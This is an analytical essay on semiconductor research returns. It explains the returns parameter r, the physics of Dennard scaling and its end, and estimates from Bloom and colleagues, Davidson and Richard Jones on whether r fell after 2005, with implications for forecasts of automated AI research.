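# Have the Returns to Semiconductor Research Been Stable Since the End of Dennard Scaling?

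## How research returns in chips are measured, and how chips improved before and after 2005

Computer chips have improved exponentially for more than half a century. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors a dollar could buy was doubling every year. (Transistors are the electronic switches that carry out a chip's computations.) In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, and the industry kept to roughly that pace for decades, according to *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019), a report by the Computing Community Consortium (CCC). Keeping that pace has taken more and more research. Economists summarise the relation between research and progress in one number, the returns parameter r.

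The way chips improve changed around 2005. Until then, manufacturers relied on Dennard scaling, under which shrinking transistors made them faster without making the chip run hotter. When this stopped working, the industry put several processors on each chip, then designed chips for narrow kinds of computation, and recently changed the light used to print them. Anyone who estimates a single value of r from the whole fifty-year record and projects it forward assumes that the return on research changed little, if at all, after 2005.

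### The returns parameter

The returns parameter r is the number of times a measure of chip progress doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. One such measure is FLOP/$, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per dollar of its price. If the industry has spent 1,000 researcher-years improving FLOP/$, another 1,000 will double the cumulative effort. If FLOP/$ rises 32-fold during that second 1,000, it has doubled five times and r is 5. If it only doubles, r is 1.

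Effort here means everything spent on research up to a given date, because technology builds on all earlier work. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that doubling a field's workforce does not immediately double its level of technology.

The standard model behind r is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Researchers have since applied it to particular technologies, computer hardware among them, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) describe in *Estimating Idea Production*. It gives the growth rate of a technology:

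(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of the technology, for instance FLOP/$, so the left-hand side is its proportional growth per year. I is that year's research input, measured either as the number of researchers or as spending divided by researchers' wages. The constant θ sets the overall pace of growth.

The diminishing-returns exponent β measures how strongly past progress slows further progress. At β = 0.2, a given research team achieves about 13% less growth each time A doubles. The parallelisation exponent λ measures how much a year's progress increases with that year's research effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ = 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

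The connection to cumulative effort is easiest to see with λ = 1. Multiply both sides of the equation by A, then collect the terms in A on one side:

A^(β−1) dA = θ · I dt

Integrate, and write R for cumulative research effort, counted from a time when A was negligibly small:

A^β = βθ · R, so A = (βθR)^(1/β)

The technology A therefore grows as cumulative effort R to the power 1/β. Doubling R multiplies A by 2^(1/β), or 1/β doublings, so r = 1/β.

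For other values of λ, suppose that research effort grows at a steady rate g_I and the technology at a steady rate g_A. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if A^(−β) · I^λ stays constant, which requires β · g_A = λ · g_I. Hence

r = g_A / g_I = λ/β

With r = 5, research effort must double every ten years, growing about 7% a year, for chips to double in FLOP/$ every two years. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.2 has the same r as a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, and the two look alike while effort grows smoothly. But if the number of researchers suddenly doubles, progress becomes twice as fast in the first field and only 1.4 times as fast in the second.

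The value of r determines how quickly the effort needed to double A rises. If A grows as R^r, then R grows as A^(1/r), and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. At r = 5 that factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 15% more effort than the last. After twenty doublings, which amount to a millionfold improvement, the effort needed for a doubling has risen sixteenfold. At r = 2 each doubling takes 41% more effort than the last, and at r = 1 it takes twice as much.

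This is also why r must be distinguished from research productivity, which is the yearly growth rate of the technology divided by that year's research effort. With λ = 1, research productivity equals θ · A^(−β), so it falls whenever A rises, even if β and r stay fixed. At r = 5, a millionfold improvement reduces it to a sixteenth of its starting value. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computer hardware among the fields where the same rate of progress has come to require substantially more research labour. That is a fall in research productivity, which is expected even when r is constant. If r itself had fallen, the research effort needed for each successive doubling would have started rising faster than before.

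The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues did this in 2020 for several industries and for the US economy. Erdil and colleagues call the method naive and its results rough, because the ratio equals λ/β only when the technology and research effort have both been growing steadily for some time.

The error can be large. Suppose that r is 5 and λ is 1, and that effort has long grown by 7% a year and FLOP/$ by 35% (both continuously compounded). If growth in effort then jumps to 14%, FLOP/$ at first still grows by 35% a year, because a year of extra hiring adds little to the stock of past research. The ratio therefore falls to 2.5, and ten years later it has recovered only to about 4, though r is still 5. Comparing A with cumulative effort avoids this error (at least when λ is 1), but it requires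 an estimate of all the research done before the data begin.

Forecasters of AI care about r because better chips let the same budget run more AI systems, and those systems might one day do the chip research. If research is fully automated and nothing else limits it, effort is proportional to the technology. Substituting I = cA, where c is a constant, gives a growth rate of θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β), which rises with A when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research group Epoch AI, derives this condition for AI software, and the algebra is the same for chips. At r = 5 and λ = 1, each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce while the next doubling needs only 15% more work, so it takes 57% as long as the one before. At r = 1 the doubling time stays constant, and below 1 it lengthens. Davidson and colleagues,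 who start from a value of about five for chip technology, judge that r is comfortably above 1 even after they allow for a decline over time. Epoch AI adds that physical experiments or computing power may hold research back however many AI researchers there are, in which case the simple condition makes accelerating growth look more likely than it is. In newer models, such as the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), chips are one of several sectors whose advances speed up one another's research, so the return in each sector still matters. Automation would also increase research effort suddenly, which makes the simple ratio unreliable, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research outside steady growth as work still to do.

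### How Dennard scaling worked

The transistors in nearly all modern chips each have a gate, a small electrode on a thin insulating layer above the silicon. A voltage on the gate opens a channel in the silicon and lets current through. The voltage at which the channel opens is the threshold voltage.

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Robert Dennard, Fritz Gaensslen and four colleagues at IBM described how to shrink a transistor without impairing its operation. They divided every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor κ. They also divided the voltages by κ and multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the electrons move at the same speed as before.

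The current through the transistor falls by a factor of κ. So does its capacitance, which is the amount of charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt. Capacitance is proportional to area, which falls by κ², divided by insulator thickness, which falls by κ. The delay of a circuit is the time the current needs to deliver the charge, or capacitance times voltage divided by current. All three quantities fall by κ, so the delay also falls by κ and the circuit becomes κ times faster. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ². The transistor's area falls by the same factor, so the power per unit of area does not change.

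Dennard and colleagues tested the rules for κ = 5 by building two sets of devices, whose gate insulators were 100 and 20 nanometres thick. When they plotted the small device's currents and voltages on scales reduced by a factor of five, the curves closely matched those of the large one.

With each manufacturing generation, κ was typically about 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Twice as many transistors then fit on a chip of the same size and cost. Each switched 1.4 times as fast on half the power, so the chip gave off no more heat than its predecessor. Together, the gains in transistor count and speed raised the chip's computing capacity nearly threefold. Research into printing finer patterns therefore improved density, speed and energy use at once, which is the main reason to suspect that the return on it fell when Dennard scaling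 ended.

The industry never followed the rule very closely, though. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005), in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, found that the supply voltage of microprocessors stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, through four generations of shrinking. Chips avoided overheating in those years because manufacturers had switched to CMOS, a style of circuit that draws significant power only while changing state and that cut a processor's consumption about tenfold. Voltage then fell in step with feature size for roughly a decade. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, estimated that over the whole history voltage had fallen only in proportion to the square root of transistor length. The years before 2005 therefore include a change of method, so a value of r fitted to them does not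 cleanly measure Dennard scaling.

### Why it stopped

A transistor leaks current even when it is switched off. Its electrons have a spread of energies that depends on temperature, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier that should hold them back. The threshold voltage sets the height of the barrier, and shrinking the transistor does not narrow the spread of energies. Dennard and colleagues noted this in 1974 as the one part of the device's behaviour that did not scale, and they worried about it mainly for memory chips.

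For a long time it hardly mattered. Threshold voltages were once around 800 millivolts, the National Research Council committee explains, and at that height the leakage was negligible. But it grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that the threshold comes down, so halving an 800-millivolt threshold multiplies it by ten thousand. By the 90-nanometre process node, leakage was adding noticeably to the power of the whole chip. (A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology; the length in its name no longer matches any feature on the chip.)

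Designers could not lower the threshold voltage any further without wasting more power than they saved. That fixed the supply voltage too, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. The gate insulator had also become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. Dennard, Cai and Kumar wrote in 2006 that it could not be made any thinner unless the industry found a different insulating material, which it soon did.

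Transistors kept shrinking after this, but at a nearly constant voltage, which makes the scaling rules much less favorable. The table compares the 1974 rules with those that Dennard, Cai and Kumar derived for a fixed voltage, assuming that wires shrink along with transistors.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by κ | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × κ² | × κ² |
| Delay | ÷ κ | ÷ κ |
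| Energy per switching event | ÷ κ³ | ÷ κ |
| Power per transistor | ÷ κ² | unchanged |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | × κ² |

With κ = 1.4, the heat a chip gives off per unit of area doubles every generation if the chip runs as fast as its transistors allow. Air cooling could not handle that increase. The National Research Council committee put its limit at about 130 watts per chip, and by the early 2000s the fastest processors were already hard to cool cheaply.

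Much of that heat came from how designers had raised clock speeds. The clock sets the pace at which a processor works through its steps. Horowitz and colleagues found that clock frequency had roughly doubled with each generation, while transistors became only about 1.4 times faster. Designers made up the difference by dividing the work into shorter steps. A clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. The shorter steps increased power consumption, and shortening them further would have brought little extra performance.

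So two sources of speed ran out at about the same time. According to the National Research Council committee, single-processor performance had grown by more than 50% a year for sixteen years before its growth slowed sharply. Clock speeds levelled off, and in its 2009 roadmap the industry expected them to at most double in a decade. Part of that slowdown would have happened even if voltages had kept falling, so clock speed is a poor guide to how much was lost when Dennard scaling ended. Transistor density kept rising and shows no comparable break at 2005. FLOP/$ lies between these two measures, because it depends on what designers could do with the extra transistors.

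The 2005 date for the end of Dennard scaling, given in the CCC report, is a convention. The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates it to 2007, when clock frequencies stopped rising and manufacturers rebuilt the transistor gate with a new insulator. According to Horowitz and colleagues, supply voltages had begun to stall at the 130-nanometre node, and one node earlier in the fastest processors. A test that compares r before and after the break should give much the same answer for any break year between about 2001 and 2007. If it does not, the result probably depends more on the choice of year than on the chips.

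### The eras in order

Each new method since 2005 has been used in addition to the older ones, and transistors have kept shrinking, so the dates below mark when each method became important.

- 1974 to about 2005: Dennard scaling. Smaller transistors at lower voltages bring density, speed and energy efficiency together, with help from CMOS circuits and shorter clock cycles.
- From about 2005: multicore processors. Manufacturers spend the extra transistors on several processors per chip, which speeds up only those programs that can divide their work.
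- From the mid-2010s: specialised chips. The National Research Council committee had expected in 2011 that limits on power would lead to a large variety of them. Google's Tensor Processing Units, built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, are the example that Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell (2021) use in *Bridging the Band Gap*.
- From about 2019: extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV). Manufacturers print the finest patterns in volume with light of 13.5 nanometres wavelength.

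## The case for one stable value of about five

The usual value of about five comes from a study of Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) reported that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They were testing a common assumption in growth economics, that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth, and they rejected it for chips and for nearly every other field they examined. They did not set out to measure r, but it can be calculated from the same figures in one line of arithmetic.

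### How Bloom and colleagues measured effort and progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues describe the method in detail in their 2017 working paper of the same title. They began with the yearly research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers from around the world. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also did research unrelated to chips, so they counted these firms' spending in proportion to the share of their US patents that concerned semiconductors. They counted all the research spending of specialists such as Intel.

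They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research budgets also pay for equipment and materials, and dividing by a wage converts these into the same unit. If companies pay weaker researchers less, the method also gives those researchers less weight, so hiring them does not inflate the measure of effort. Measured this way, yearly effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

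They simplified output growth to a constant 35% a year (continuously compounded), because the number of transistors on a processor had doubled roughly every two years since 1971. With output growth fixed, an 18-fold rise in research effort means an 18-fold fall in research productivity. That is an average decline of 6.8% a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

### From these figures to r

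Growth of 35% a year over 43 years adds up to 0.35 × 43 = 15.05 in natural logarithms. The natural logarithm of 18 is 2.89. Hence

r = 15.05 / 2.89 = 5.2

Put in doublings, density doubled about 21.5 times while yearly effort doubled 4.2 times.

The published diminishing-returns exponent implies about the same value. Bloom and colleagues divide a 7% yearly fall in research productivity by 35% growth and get β = 0.2. They assume that λ is 1, so r = λ/β is 5, or 5.1 with the less rounded 6.8%. The values 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are therefore one estimate, rounded in different places. Changing λ does not change r, because r depends only on the growth rates of density and effort. When they reran the calculation with λ = 3/4 as a check, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year, which lowers β to about 0.15 but leaves r at 5.1.

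The choice of wage matters somewhat more. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues let the wage grow one percentage point a year faster, in case the average graduate had become less able as more people went to college. Research productivity then fell by 5.8% a year, and by 5.6% when they used GDP per person instead of a wage. They report β as 0.2 in both cases, but the unrounded values imply an r of 6.0 and 6.3, respectively.

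The choice of which research to count matters most. The working paper includes several alternatives to the baseline, and the last column of the table divides 15.05 by the logarithm of each rise in effort.

| Research counted | Rise in yearly effort, 1971–2014 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm's spending, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| The same, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 6.3 |
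| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Specialists in full, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel only, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 347-fold | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is weak evidence about the field. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the research spending that Bloom and colleagues estimated for that year, so most of the 347-fold rise reflects the growth of one company. The industry-wide measures give values of r between 4.6 and 7.2, a wide range but all far above 1, the value at which fully automated research would stop accelerating.

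The blog Nintil reanalysed the same data and questioned the choice of firms. Broadcom and Analog Devices count towards the total, although probably neither ever made a chip that belongs on a Moore's law chart. Nintil therefore kept only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the equipment makers, whose research spending grew about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or 8.1-fold after dividing by wages. Nintil treated this as matching the 8-fold rise in the table, although that rise took 43 years rather than 20. With density growing at 35%, Nintil's figures give an r of 3.3. This is probably too low for the whole industry, since TSMC was a young company in 1995 and its budget grew partly because it was winning business from others. Still, it is the lowest value from any count that covers more than Intel and its rival AMD.

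The returns parameter, r, applies to cumulative research effort, but the 18-fold rise is in yearly effort. The two grow equally fast only if effort had already been growing at about 6.7% a year for a long time before 1971, which is unlikely for an industry that began with the invention of the transistor in 1947. If effort had instead grown by 15% a year until then, less research would have accumulated by 1971, cumulative effort would have risen 39-fold by 2014, and r would be 4.1. "About five" is a fair summary of the whole period, but the estimate isn't precise enough to support the second digit in 5.2.

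### Why falling research productivity is not a falling r

An 18-fold fall in research productivity is what we should expect if r is constant, so it isn't evidence that the returns to chip research have collapsed. Density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and if β is constant at 0.19 (an r of 5.2), a rise of that size reduces research productivity by a factor of 18.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the point without algebra. Chips had gone through about 25 doublings in density since the early 1970s, making them 32 million times as dense. The commentator found it odd that anyone would be surprised if the next doubling, to 64 million times the original density, took 25 times as many researchers as the first. The published factor is 18, but even these rougher numbers imply an r of 5.4.

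Research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the US economy as a whole, even though r is much higher for chips. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year for chips and by 5.3% a year for the economy. β is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy, which puts r at about 5 and 0.3. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew quickly. Demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept expanding their research even though each further doubling cost more. Had they expanded it more slowly, research productivity would have fallen more slowly too, with the same r.

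This is also why the finding has held up well. After trying various firms and deflators, Nintil concluded that no plausible analysis of the data shows constant research productivity, and suggested that technology normally takes exponentially growing effort to advance steadily. *Draft for comment*, an essay explaining the study to non-economists, likewise accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that this alone implies stagnation. According to the OECD, the dispute over the study is mainly about whether it uses the right measure of research productivity. Someone who believes that r has stayed at five can accept all of the study's numbers.

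None of this proves that r was constant. The value 5.2 is calculated from the total rises in density and effort, so it must reproduce the total fall in research productivity. A change in r would show up in the timing of that fall. At a constant 5.2, research productivity halves each time density doubles about five times, in the 2000s as in the 1970s. If the later halvings had come after only two or three doublings, r would have fallen.

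### Who relies on the number now

Two recent models of AI and economic growth have adopted a constant r of about five. The 2026 model of linked research sectors by Davidson and colleagues sets r for hardware at 5, and *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses 5.2. In GATE, investment in hardware research makes computation cheaper, cheaper computation lets AI take over more tasks, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. The value of r affects every round of this cycle. If r is 5.2, doubling cumulative hardware research makes chips about 37 times better, compared with 8 times if r is 3.

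Epoch AI treats the figure as imprecise, allowing about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in one of the exponents behind it. Since r is the ratio of λ to β, a tenfold range in either exponent would produce a tenfold range in r, from roughly 1.6 to 16 if 5.2 is in the middle on a log scale. Running the simulation only at 5.2 leaves out this uncertainty.

Both models also apply the number to something slightly different from what Bloom and colleagues measured. Bloom and colleagues estimated r for transistors per chip, but a forecaster of AI needs to know how much useful computation a chip delivers. Nintil calls transistor count the most optimistic version of Moore's law, because measures such as the speed of a single program and computations per dollar have slowed more. In their online appendix, Bloom and colleagues tried another measure of progress, the semiconductor industry's total factor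 productivity (its output relative to all the labour, capital and materials it uses). This measure gives a β of 0.3 with either of the alternative wage adjustments, so r is a little over 3.

The 2026 paper can look like new support for the older estimate, because two calculations based on different decades seem to agree. Davidson and colleagues put hardware growth at 37% a year. Dividing that by 5 gives 7.4% annual growth in the number of hardware researchers, close to the 6.8% that Bloom and colleagues found for 1971–2014.

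But the 7.4% growth in researchers is inferred from an assumed r of five, not from a count of researchers. The same division gives 12.3% for an r of three and 14.8% for an r of 2.5, so the inferred growth is consistent with whatever r is assumed. The close match shows only that 37% is close to 35%, meaning that hardware has lately improved about as fast as Bloom and colleagues assumed density did. That is of some interest, since a sharp slowdown in hardware would have counted against a constant r. Testing whether the return on research has held up requires a separate measurement of how fast research effort has grown in recent years. Growth of 7% a year would mean that r is still about five, while growth of 12% a year for long enough would mean that it is nearer three.

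### The assumption of steady growth in density

The record of transistor counts is the best reason to think that r was constant and did not merely average five. Bloom and colleagues plot the counts from 1971 on a logarithmic scale, and they follow a nearly straight line. Over that period manufacturers switched to CMOS circuits, stopped lowering the supply voltage and began to put several processors on each chip. People often predicted that Moore's law would soon slow. If the return on research had changed with each method, companies would have had to adjust their spending by just the right amount each time to keep the line straight. A constant return explains the record with less coincidence, and anyone who argues for a lower value today has to explain why the latest change of method differs from the earlier ones.

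The main objection is that Bloom and colleagues used a constant 35% growth rate for density instead of the yearly record, so their calculation cannot reveal a break in output in 2005 or any other year. This was a cautious choice for their own question, since, as they point out, any slowdown would only have strengthened their finding that research productivity fell. But it is not cautious for estimating r, because slower density growth with the same growth in effort means a lower r. Only a change in the growth of effort could still show up, and a single ratio for the whole period averages it out.

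The problem is worse because only nine of the sample's 43 years come after 2005, and the last is 2014, before specialised chips became important and before EUV entered volume production. Suppose that density grew by 35% a year until 2005 and by 25% a year afterwards, while effort grew at its average rate throughout. Density's total log growth would be 14.15 instead of 15.05, and r would be 4.9 for the whole period but 3.7 for the years after 2005. So the return could have fallen by more than a quarter after Dennard scaling ended, and the figure for the whole period would still round to five.

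## The case that returns fell

Two analyses split the record into periods, and both imply a lower r after about 2005. In a table in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), r drops from about 7 to between 4 and 5. (Davidson later led the 2025 and 2026 papers by Davidson and colleagues.) *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on the blog Soft Machines, implies a much steeper fall, because the research cost of doubling a processor's speed kept rising at the same rate while speed improved more and more slowly. Both analyses take their research spending figures from Bloom and colleagues, so they differ from the case for a constant r mainly in how they measure progress.

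### Davidson's estimates by period

Davidson wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, to forecast how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. The forecast needed a value of r for hardware. Davidson divided the growth rate of FLOP/$ by the growth rate of cumulative research spending in four periods:

| Period | Cumulative effort, yearly growth | FLOP/$, yearly growth | r |
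|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

The growth rates are continuously compounded, so at 61% FLOP/$ doubled about every 14 months, and at 23% it doubled every three years. Between 2008 and 2018 cumulative effort rose by 72%, or 0.78 doublings, while FLOP/$ rose tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. That gives the r of 4.3, about 40% below the value for the earlier period.

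This fall in r explains only part of the slowdown in FLOP/$, because effort also grew more slowly. If r had stayed at 7.1, effort growth of 5.4% would have produced FLOP/$ growth of 38%. Slower effort growth therefore explains the drop from 61% to 38%, and the lower r explains the further drop to 23%. Davidson doesn't give this breakdown but also finds that a model with constant r predicts only part of the slowdown.

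The average for 1970–2018 reflects little of the fall in r, because the last decade accounted for only a seventh of the increase in the logarithm of cumulative effort.

The spending data are the stronger half of the calculation. Davidson used a series that weights firms by their semiconductor patents and includes equipment makers, and adjusted it for inflation instead of dividing it by a wage. The series stops in 2015, so Davidson extended it at its recent growth rate. The extension has little effect on the result, since three years of spending are a small part of the accumulated total. Even if yearly spending had grown by 10% in those years instead of about 4%, r for 2008–2018 would be about 4.1.

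The data on FLOP/$ are much thinner. The first three rows use values from only three dates, 1970, 2008 and 2018, which Davidson read off a chart in an appendix to *Bio Anchors*, an earlier forecast of AI progress by Ajeya Cotra. Both of the shorter periods depend on the 2008 value, and an error in it pushes their results in opposite directions. If FLOP/$ in 2008 was half the value Davidson used, r is 7.0 before 2008 and 5.5 afterwards. If it was twice as high, r is 7.4 and 3.0. The later estimate is therefore far less certain than the earlier one. For r to be the same in both periods, though, the 2008 value would have to be nearly four times too high, which is a large error even on a chart that spans eleven orders of magnitude.

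The table also doesn't show when returns fell, because a sudden drop in 2005 or 2012, or a gradual decline, could produce the same three data points. The year 2008 is simply the date of the middle data point; Davidson did not test it as a break year. Dennard scaling had ended a few years earlier, so the first period includes some years that belong with the second. Correcting for this changes little, since r before 2005 would be 7.3 if the later growth rates applied from 2005 onwards.

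If λ is below 1, meaning that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, returns probably fell more than the table suggests. Davidson notes that a change in the growth of effort then takes longer to affect the growth of FLOP/$. Progress in 2008–2018 would therefore have depended more on the rapid growth in effort of earlier decades, and with a constant r it should have slowed less than it did.

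### Why Davidson chose 5.2

Davidson took the graphics processor figure, 5.2, as the median estimate of r today. Davidson writes that r could be higher if returns revert to their long-run level, or lower if they are now worse than in 2008–2018. The forecasting model also reduces r towards zero as FLOP/$ approaches physical limits. Davidson describes the estimates in this part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

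Davidson's 5.2 describes the price-performance of one kind of chip over 16 recent years. It is unrelated to the 5.2 that follows from Bloom and colleagues' figures for transistor density. For the period closest to the one Bloom and colleagues studied, Davidson's value is 6.7. A forecaster who takes 5.2 from Davidson is therefore using a value from after the fall, which is not evidence that r has always been about five.

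The default exponents for hardware research in *GATE*'s parameter table are 0.14 and 0.0769. Their ratio is 1.8, a still lower value, but GATE is supposed to use 5.2. Replacing 0.14 with 0.4 would give 5.2. The 1.8 looks more like an inconsistency than a measurement, so it isn't evidence that returns fell.

### The rising cost of a faster processor

Richard Jones agrees with Bloom and colleagues that chip research has become less productive, but thinks they chose the wrong measure of progress. He argues that computing power is what matters to users and the wider economy, and that its growth slowed after 2004.

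The evidence for this slowdown comes from a well-known chart in John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*. It shows how fast leading microprocessors run a standard set of programs, compared with a minicomputer from 1978. According to the opening chapter of the newest edition, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), speed rose by about 25% a year until the mid-1980s, by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, and by 23% a year from 2003 to 2011. For the years after 2011, Richard Jones, who used the previous edition, gives 9%. The new edition puts growth at just under 12% a year until 2015 and 9% since then. (These are ordinary yearly percentages, unlike Davidson's.)

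Richard Jones then estimated the research cost of doubling processor speed at different dates, multiplying a year's research spending by the number of years a doubling takes. A doubling takes 1.7 years at 52% growth and 8 years at 9%, so with the same yearly budget it costs almost five times as much at the slower rate. Jones made the estimate for the whole industry and for Intel alone, adjusting spending for inflation. In both cases the cost of a doubling rose by about 18% a year, or doubled roughly every four years.

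If r were constant, the cost would still rise, but by a fixed percentage per doubling of speed. It should therefore have risen more slowly when doublings became less frequent, but according to Richard Jones's figures it didn't.

The size of the implied fall follows from the standard model. Write C for the cost of a doubling and g_A for the continuously compounded growth rate of speed. With λ = 1,

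C = I · ln 2 / g_A = (ln 2 / θ) · A^β

so C grows at the rate β · g_A. If C rises by 18% a year, then

β = ln 1.18 / g_A and r = 1/β = g_A / ln 1.18

For 1986–2003, g_A is ln 1.52, or 0.42. Dividing ln 1.18, or 0.166, by g_A gives a β of 0.40, and so an r of 2.5. With the same β, the cost of a doubling should have risen by only about 8.5% a year after 2003 and 3.5% a year after 2011. For it to keep rising by 18% a year, β has to double to 0.80 after 2003, for an r of 1.25, and reach 1.9 after 2011, for an r of 0.5. These values of β and r are derived from the published growth rates; Richard Jones did not calculate them.

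All three values are too low because the calculation counts slowdowns in progress twice. Taken literally, they would mean that r is now below 1, so that even fully automated chip research would slow down over time. The double counting arises because the cost of a doubling jumps whenever progress slows. When growth fell from 52% to 23%, for example, each doubling took twice as long and cost twice as much. The 18% trend already includes these jumps, so dividing the lower growth rate by that trend counts the slowdown again. From 1988, where Richard Jones's chart of processor speed begins, to 2014, the two slowdowns multiplied the cost of a doubling by 4.9, which accounts for about 6 percentage points of its yearly growth. The remaining growth of about 10.5% a year (continuously compounded) comes from higher spending. The last column of the table uses this lower rate.

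| Period | Yearly growth in speed | r from the 18% trend | r without the jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| After 2011 | 9% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Removing the jumps raises every value by the same proportion, so r still falls by about 80%. It is much less clear whether r ends up below 1. Richard Jones estimated the 18% trend by eye from unsmoothed yearly figures, a method Jones calls "a bit crude". The trend also can't have been steady, because research spending levelled off around 2000 and only began to rise again from 2010. Cumulative effort is a better guide when spending is this uneven. Dividing the growth in speed by Davidson's growth rates for cumulative effort gives an r of 4.9 for 1986–2003 (at 8.5%) and 1.6 after 2011 (at 5.4%), a fall of two-thirds that leaves r above 1.

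The most recent growth rate is uncertain. In an earlier post, *Technological innovation in the linear age*, Richard Jones quotes the textbook's previous edition, which put growth in speed at only 3.5% a year since 2015. The newest edition, with data up to about 2022, puts it at 9% a year since 2015. On the 18% trend, that revision alone raises r from 0.2 to 0.5.

Processor speed is also a narrow measure. It leaves out price, so it misses improvements that make chips cheaper. The benchmark measures how quickly a chip runs one program, so it also misses much of the benefit of multicore designs. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* notes that its results typically cover chips with at most eight processors. The textbook's growth rates imply that speed rose about 3.8-fold between 2008 and 2018, whereas FLOP/$ rose tenfold in Davidson's table. Speed may better reflect the gains for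 someone who runs ordinary office software, but FLOP/$ is more relevant to forecasting AI because AI computations divide easily among many processors.

Measuring the fall from 1986–2003 exaggerates it further. Growth of 52% a year was exceptional, and the 23% that followed was close to the rate before 1986. The textbook attributes the fast years partly to better processor design, including simpler instruction sets that let a chip carry out several instructions at once. Improvements in the underlying technology, including circuit design, would have produced growth of about 35% a year on their own. In log terms, growth after 2003 was about a third below that 35% rate, compared with half below the 52% rate.

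Richard Jones also predicted that companies would stop paying for better chips. Intel spent $12 billion on research in 2015, and he projected that the next doubling of processor speed would cost more than $100 billion. The number of companies making the most advanced chips had already fallen from four to three. His prediction is about demand as much as returns. A doubling that costs $100 billion is unaffordable for a maker of office computers but may be cheap for an industry that spends several times as much on AI chips each year, even though r is the same in both cases.

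### A sudden drop or a steady decline

The claim that returns fell could mean that they dropped once, around 2005, and stayed at a new level. It could also mean that they have been declining all along, with the end of Dennard scaling as only one of several setbacks.

Forecasts differ considerably depending on whether r dropped once or declined steadily. If it dropped once to 4.3, it is still 4.3 today. If it declined at a steady percentage rate from 7.1 in 1989 to 4.3 in 2013, the midpoints of Davidson's two periods, it would be about 3.3 in 2026 and would keep falling.

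The processor speeds fit a decline in stages better than a single drop. Growth slowed in 2003, in 2011 and around 2015, and *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* attributes each slowdown to a different cause. In 2003 the causes were heat and a shortage of instructions that a processor could run in parallel. After 2011, programs could make little use of additional processors because some of their steps have to happen in order. Since around 2015, the main cause has been the slowing of Moore's law. If each method of improving chips runs out in turn, returns can keep falling without any single cause.

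Transistor counts, the best evidence for a constant r, have lately begun to fall behind too. The textbook's 2010 edition described a new Intel processor with 1.17 billion transistors. The authors calculate that a chip in 2022 would have had 106 billion if counts had doubled every two years, but Apple's M2 had 20 billion. Over the 13 years their calculation implies, the count doubled every 3.2 years, or grew 22% a year. If cumulative effort grew by 5.4% a year, r for transistor counts was about 4. However, the comparison depends heavily on the choice of chip, because the M2 is a laptop processor and much larger chips were on sale in 2022.

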